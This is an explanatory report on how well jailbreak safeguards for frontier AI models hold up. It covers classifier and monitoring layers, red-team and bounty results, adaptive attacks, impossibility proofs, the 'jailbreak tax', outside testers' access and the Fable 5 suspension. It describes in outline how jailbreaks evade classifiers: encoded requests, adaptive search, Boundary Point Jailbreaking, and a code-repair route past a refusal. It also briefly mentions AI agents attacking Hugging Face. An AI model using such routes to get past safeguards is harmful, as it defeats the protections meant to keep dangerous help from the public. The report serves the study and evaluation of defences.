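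The same arithmetic explains why two stages help. A probe that flagged 5.5% of 10 million requests would flag 550,000, which is too many to refuse. The larger classifier checks the flagged requests again before any are refused, so the probe can be oversensitive.

It also means that staff monitoring a service can't treat one flag as evidence of bad intent. Patterns over time are more informative. In the example above, a harmless user who sends 200 requests will trigger the classifier about once on average, while someone who sends 50 harmful requests will trigger it about 50 times. Real accounts are harder to tell apart, because a virologist may trigger the classifier constantly and an attacker with a good universal jailbreak may never trigger it.

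For Astra, OpenAI expanded what its monitoring systems can consider for high-risk users and worked on safeguards that can connect evidence across conversations. It also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Much less public evidence exists about monitoring than about classifiers. Researchers usually record whether a prompt worked, not whether the company would have later noticed and banned the account.

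### Attacks have become more expensive

Expert attackers now need far longer to break the best-protected models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's team took about 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model, using a publicly known weakness. The newer model took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

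But the team succeeded, as it had on every system it had tested by then. Its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The comparison covers only two models and one team of attackers. Davies, whose team did the work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The improvement also wasn't universal. When his team tested the latest models from different companies, it broke some in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours.

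The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training. Greater capability can even help an attacker, for instance when the model can interpret a language or encoding that its classifier can't.

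Anthropic's own tests also suggest that attacks have become harder. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that could get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

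Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a system like the 2025 one. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Participants made 198,000 attempts against the final system over roughly 1,700 hours and found one vulnerability, which didn't work on all eight questions.

With so few successes, luck could explain some of the difference. If the final system had been no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't, and the tests also differed in their details. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

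An intermediate version of the system gives a further reason for caution. Participants made 569,000 attempts without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

OpenAI reports a similar trend. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations and used intensive automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks that its safeguards missed. For Astra, it put more work into the model itself. OpenAI says in the system card that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Each company chooses the attacks in its own tests, so the results can't show how different companies' safeguards compare.

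### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues made that comparison for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 mostly public jailbreak techniques and generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. They tried the combinations on four companies' flagship models, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

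They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these five areas. To save money, they first tried each combination on a few requests and ran the full set only if it did well.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
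| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks alone on Grok 4.5 at $24. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on the cost of a random search, if there is a jailbreak to find. An attacker with a better method might spend less. These costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

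GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked the public version, which also had OpenAI's other safeguards around it. This is only weak evidence that classifiers stop much of what gets past refusal training, because the two sets of tests used different attacks, and an attack that succeeded half the time wouldn't have counted as universal.

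Newer models weren't always safer. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none of those ten was universal on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, though, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails against a well-protected model can try another one. Strong classifiers on Fable 5 don't prevent misuse of Gemini or Grok, so the classifiers' benefit to the public depends partly on how much more Fable 5 could have helped the attacker than those models can.

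The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low, because in a sample that people checked, the automated grader missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks but counted only 2% of failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The more important limitation, which concerns the two stronger models, is that all the attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

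### Attackers who adapt

Filters can look very effective in tests that use only known attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten published attacks and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. They argue that earlier studies probably overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice, because those studies tested models without filters.

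However, the filters often gave different results. For one attack on Llama 3.1, Xin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter missed 76% of attempts, Meta's Llama Guard missed 20%, GradSafe missed all of them, and Meta's PromptGuard missed none. A developer could catch more attacks by running many filters at once, but the false alarms would add up. Six filters that each wrongly block a different 0.5% of harmless requests would together block 3%.

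In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team attacked each one by repeatedly trying a prompt and using the result to improve the next attempt. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

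Both studies tested PromptGuard, though perhaps in different versions. Against nine fixed attacks on Llama 3.1, it missed at most 2% of the attempts using any one attack. Against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, it failed more than 90% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters they tested, still failed 71% of the time, and combining filters didn't solve the problem.

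Human attackers did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of tasks, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search.

These results are a good reason to ignore any claim of robustness that relies on a fixed list of attacks, but they are weaker evidence about Fable or Astra. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could fail at all, so they allowed the attacker plenty of computing power. Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The automated attacker could also see each filter's confidence score, which shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. On a company's service, an attacker may learn only that the system blocked the request, and repeated failures may get the account banned.

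The experiments by the AI Security Institute and Anthropic are better evidence about hosted models, because skilled people adapted their attacks to systems much like those that companies deploy. The attackers often succeeded, but it took them many hours.

### What the impossibility proofs show

If attackers keep succeeding, perhaps no defence can work. Two groups have proved mathematical results that seem to support this, one about safety training and the other about filters.

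Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes α, the weight on bad behaviour, very small. But a prompt changes the weights. Each sentence that P₋ would have been more likely to write than P₊ makes the model behave more like P₋. If β is a lower bound on how strongly an average sentence of this kind favours P₋ (measured on a logarithmic scale), then there is a prompt of

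(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's expected behaviour to within ε of a chosen bad level.

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour much rarer helps surprisingly little. If α is about two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, it gives about six. These values of α and β fall within the ranges the researchers estimated for Meta's Llama models: 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β.

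The theorem assumes that the model divides into two components in this way, that they remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that P₋ behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes fixed weights and doesn't account for filters outside the model. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness, which are very different from detailed technical help. Wolf and colleagues built their prompts using a version of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly, and an attacker on a closed model usually has nothing equivalent.

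In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their main proof about filters on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a certain amount of computing time to solve. They construct a model that can solve such a puzzle and follow a harmful instruction hidden inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the harmful prompt from a harmless one.

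This requires a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, a model that behaves in this peculiar way, and a filter that uses much less computing power than the model and has no access to its internal workings while it runs. Ball and colleagues' separate result for filters that check answers holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It concerns harm that is difficult to recognise from the answer itself. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

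Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof are contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later caused real damage. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in software on the Ethereum blockchain. A simpler version of the imbalance they describe already exists when a model understands an encoding that its classifier can't read. They conclude that filters outside the model won't be enough. Anthropic's probe fits that conclusion fairly well because it reads the model's activations, which the filters in the main proof don't have.

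Both proofs establish that a successful prompt exists under certain conditions, but an attacker still has to find one, often with little feedback and at the risk of losing the account. The proofs therefore don't show that every deployed system is easy to break. Measured attacks have required anything from $24 to many hours of expert work, a range that would be hard to explain if the proofs alone determined how hard a system is to break.

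Even if a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, once someone publishes it, other people may be able to copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it. How well a classifier protects a model therefore depends on how quickly the developer learns about new attacks and retrains the classifier.

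## Why do outsiders find what internal testing missed?

Even after long internal testing, developers learn about many new attacks from people outside the company. Researchers at Amazon found the minor jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best one initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and added safeguards reduced that to zero. The UK AI Security Institute also attacked the system in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every one, often within hours. It expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

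Several causes lie behind results like these, and some would remain even if every developer tested as hard as it could.

### More tries after release

Suppose testers make n independent tries at jailbreaking a model and none succeeds. The highest true success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tries all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.1%. At 0.1%, a million tries after release would produce about 1,000 successes. The true rate may be much lower, but even if only one try in 100,000 works, a million tries by the public would produce about ten successes, while testers who make 3,000 tries have a 97% chance of seeing none. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million failures in a row.

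Some failures are so rare that a test of thousands of replies can miss them. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new replies to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. A test of 3,000 such replies would have a 77% chance of containing no violations. The estimate comes from ordinary conversations, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks.

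The formula also makes testing look more reassuring than it is. Three thousand variations on one idea provide less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ideas, so the real limit is usually higher than 0.1%. No number of failed attacks can rule out a kind of attack the testers never tried.

### Attackers learn and share

Real attackers do better than a fixed success rate suggests because they learn from each failure. If a jailbreak has to get three things right, and a random guess at each has a 1% chance, someone who guesses all three at once succeeds about once in a million tries. Someone who can tell from the replies which parts are working can solve them one at a time, which takes about 300 tries on average.

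Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an automated system, built by government testers, that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Sharing jailbreaks helps outsiders even more, because anyone who reads about one can start from something that works. Davies's team did this and broke one model in ten minutes.

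### Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers

Anthropic tested its first classifiers in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. It first invited 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, to attack a prototype. In February 2025, after publishing those results, it let anyone try to jailbreak a later system. The table combines figures from *Constitutional Classifiers* and Anthropic's post about the public challenge.

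| | Invited testing | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed the first question, out of 13,960 who tried |
| Estimated effort | over 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours by the 339 |
| Questions | ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | usually one retry after learning which answers counted | automatic grading throughout |
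| Answered every question | none of 113 reports | four participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, plus one borderline case |

The systems differed in ways that favoured the public. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it harder to attack but impractical as a product. Anthropic then built updated classifiers that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and the challenge apparently used such a system. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge. On a live service, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

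It is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed, but the two results could easily have differed by chance, even with an identical system and identical rules. If one serious participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 equally capable invited testers has a 58% chance of finding none.

The timing in the public challenge also suggests that people were learning. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, and then four people did in the last two. If each success had been equally likely on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming that late would have been less than 1%. But the levels took time to work through, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, which could also explain the late successes.

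### When both sides are right

The challenge also shows how a company and its critics can describe the same system differently without either being wrong, since 339 people got at least one harmful answer but only one found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's earlier statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the prototype was ambiguous in the same way. To count as universal, one jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak would still have shown a worrying gap if it worked on only some of the questions. Nine reports described jailbreaks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than six of the ten, but none counted as universal.

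Anthropic used the stricter test because it was worried about people without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't check the answers themselves. It also found that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grader. Some used questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, while others contained very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

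The choice of subject creates a similar mismatch, since companies protect some subjects far better than others. A company can report "no universal jailbreak found" after months of testing on biology, while an outsider can report that the model was "jailbroken on day one" because it wrote an insulting poem.

### Government testers and OpenAI's 2025 systems

Internal tests often reuse a fixed set of attacks, which makes models easy to compare but gives little idea of what a determined attacker could do. ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code, gave safe answers to between 98.7% and 99.6% of requests in a test of known jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Yet over four rounds of testing and fixing, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product.

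OpenAI's tests used requests about subjects such as violence and crime, while the institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. Even OpenAI's results got worse when subject experts wrote the prompts. On difficult biology requests from red-teamers with PhDs, the model on its own gave safe answers 87.9% of the time, so the other safeguards had to catch the rest.

The institute had special access as well as expertise. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal policies on biological misuse. Testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decided whether to block an answer. OpenAI turned off account bans for them and sometimes switched off individual safeguards so they could attack the others separately.

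The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some problems in the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained classifiers to deal with others. It patched all seven universal attacks. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a new universal attack, and its attempts set off many warnings.

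Those warnings matter because a real attacker could have lost the account before finishing. OpenAI checked this separately by sending two days of red-teaming traffic to its enforcement staff, who banned every active tester. The institute's results therefore show what a skilled team can find with inside help, but overstate what the same team could do as ordinary customers.

A team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. They appeared useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but the team, which knew both conventional cybersecurity and AI, found that it could exploit them by also hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

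While testing OpenAI's released product, CAISI found an attack that combined prompt injection with ordinary security flaws. It was not a jailbreak. CAISI had used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked. A specialist in only AI security or only conventional security could easily have missed the attack. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had first dismissed the vulnerabilities, but OpenAI says CAISI made the initial misjudgement. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

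Anthropic gave both institutes similar access, including live classifier scores. The company says public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws that take deep technical knowledge to detect. The specialists found one universal jailbreak serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just patching that flaw.

### Deadlines and moving targets

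Testing before release has to stop by launch day, even if testers are still finding problems. Four private organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI released it on 9 July. FAR.AI had two weeks to test ChatGPT Agent and spent 40 hours on it. It found three attacks that got past some layers of defence but not all.

The last fixes before a launch are the hardest to check. The AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying whether the final safeguards worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

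A small error in how engineers connect the layers can make a good classifier ineffective. During Anthropic's invited testing, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but a bug let through up to 128 more tokens before the system stopped it. The UK testers found similar faults at OpenAI, where harmful content could enter or leave the product without reaching the moderation system. Testing a model or classifier by itself would miss both problems.

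The product also keeps changing after launch. ChatGPT Agent launched with memory turned off and network access restricted, and OpenAI said it might revisit both decisions. OpenAI has also pointed out that the tools and software around a model can change how the system performs. Each change gives attackers something new to try. This cause is the least well documented, because it is inferred from how these systems work rather than from a known jailbreak that a later change made possible.

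### Do developers have reasons not to look?

A less charitable explanation is that companies don't want to find too much, because a serious flaw can delay a launch. They also usually decide what outsiders may test, how long they have and what they may publish. OpenAI chose the biology questions that the government institutes used on ChatGPT Agent. In September 2026 it set out seven principles for outside assessors, including giving companies time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

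However, a company's own staff can see far more of the system than outsiders can, and they fix many flaws that nobody outside hears about. In one testing campaign for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's invited biosafety experts made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its risk thresholds. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed each of the 16 or decided after review that its policies allowed the content.

If a company fixes every flaw its own team finds, outsiders can find only what the team missed, however good the team is. Because of this strong selection effect, judging the team also requires knowing how many flaws it found. Two teams could test the same unpatched version separately and compare their lists. The smaller the overlap, the more flaws this would suggest remained undiscovered. Fixing the internal findings before outsiders test the model is sensible, but it prevents this comparison.

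OpenAI published the institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, along with the prediction that there would be more. This doesn't fit the theory that companies simply hide bad results. OpenAI had already found signs of the same weak area in its own tests. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system missed about 19% of risky cybersecurity activity, compared with about 5% in biology.

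But OpenAI still released the model after working to fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported. It argued that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that safeguards should make them slow and difficult to find. That policy is defensible, but it means that outside testers can find a serious problem without being able to delay the release. The incentive to launch seems to matter more here than any reluctance to look for problems. It is much harder to know how often companies keep bad results to themselves.

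### How much access outsiders have now

OpenAI gave outside organisations more access for jailbreak testing of GPT-5.6 than it had for earlier launches. They could use a system that behaved like the real product, read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Getting feedback on each safeguard separately speeds up the search for jailbreaks, but outside testing now depends heavily on information that only OpenAI can provide.

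Some evaluators want access much earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes three weeks of testing by METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. METR was assessing dangers that can arise inside a company before release, such as a model sabotaging research. It found no catastrophic risk, but noted that if it had, the best time to act would already have passed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch.

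After that incident, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

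Outside assessors can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

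The publication rules are less restrictive than they might have been. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

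It also won't do much to close the gap in jailbreak testing, at least at first. The initial assessments focus on whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. Government institutes, hired red-teamers and members of the public still do most of the work of finding out whether a customer can get past a released model's safeguards.

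## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

When outsiders report a jailbreak, someone has to decide how to respond, from issuing a routine patch to taking the model offline. In June 2026, Anthropic thought a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was minor, while the US government thought it was serious enough to justify export controls. They disagreed partly because the harm a jailbreak can do depends on how much of the model's ability it makes available.

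### What a jailbroken model can still do

A model that answers a harmful request may answer it badly. This is hard to test directly, because it takes an expert to tell a working weapon design from a useless one, and few researchers have an unguarded copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke the models, and checked whether the answers were right. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that a jailbreak costs:

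jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy.

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so failing to get answers doesn't by itself raise a technique's jailbreak tax.

Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was highest for techniques that used another language model to rewrite the request. Techniques that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes, so attack success rate was a poor guide to how useful the answers were. The tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version.

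That gave defenders some hope that a jailbreak complicated enough to beat strong safeguards would also ruin the answers. In May 2026, four Anthropic researchers tested this on newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

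When jailbroken, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all the jailbreaks.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
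|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to bioweapons) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Two-thirds of Opus's remaining loss comes from the cloning questions. On the other four sets it lost about three percentage points on average.

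Stronger models lose less mainly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in some kind of code, and weaker models often can't decode it. A better model therefore helps an attacker who uses an ability that refusal training never covered, because it is more likely both to understand the disguised request and to answer it correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack developed by a team at the UK AI Security Institute that exploits a classifier's decisions to allow or block inputs. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its biology classifiers, the attack got past the classifier for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful requests and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not degrade the answers more.

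The two studies agree that the jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's performance after a jailbreak, varies greatly between techniques and is close to zero for some. They disagree about whether it is smaller for stronger models. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and didn't include the rewriting attacks that had reduced performance so much in the 2025 study. Rewriting can remove details from a question, and a stronger model can't recover them even if it is better at decoding disguised questions.

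Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out open-ended biology research under nine jailbreaks. Its scores fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice sets. The model also repeatedly failed to maintain the disguise, so a monitor would probably have noticed. This result is important because a real attack is more like a research project than a quiz, but an attacker who designed a jailbreak for long tasks might do much better.

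The study covers only one company's models, and Anthropic's current classifiers block most of its 28 jailbreaks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because it is inconvenient for their employer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms by June 2026. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In April, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, then upset security officials by adding about 50 organisations to a list those officials had approved. This background comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which reconstructs events from interviews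 with people on several sides.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. It said that thousands of hours of testing, including by the US government and the AI Security Institute, had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable. Expert testers still had some success. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation that the AI Security Institute had jailbroken single exchanges within hours and longer tasks within days.

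Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also raised concerns about other companies' models. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

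On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort.

The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone. According to Nolan, the government had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model the public was already using.

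Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

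CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls came off, as Tom's Hardware also reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view of the old safeguards accurately, the department had effectively shut down a system whose safeguards its own experts considered strong.

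### Two readings of one finding

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's case in a 13 June post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, only Fable's guardrails kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and a trusted partner had shown that those guardrails could fail. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. In Sacks's view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

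The claim that Amodei refused comes from Sacks's account of a private conversation. Anthropic did keep the models online until the order arrived, and it argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that several weaker models could find them too. Those models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, five of them its own, could also match the one piece of exploit code that Fable had written.

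The administration may have had another reason to act. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The government has not published any evidence for this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The most useful outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic gave Moussouris a copy of the report and asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws first. The researchers then did several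 steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. The exploit code Anthropic described and the test scripts Moussouris described may be the same thing, since one way to check a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

Moussouris was chosen by Anthropic and had campaigned against the controls, so isn't a completely disinterested judge. But Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying for the work (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter making similar arguments, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their support is little evidence for the finding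 itself, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

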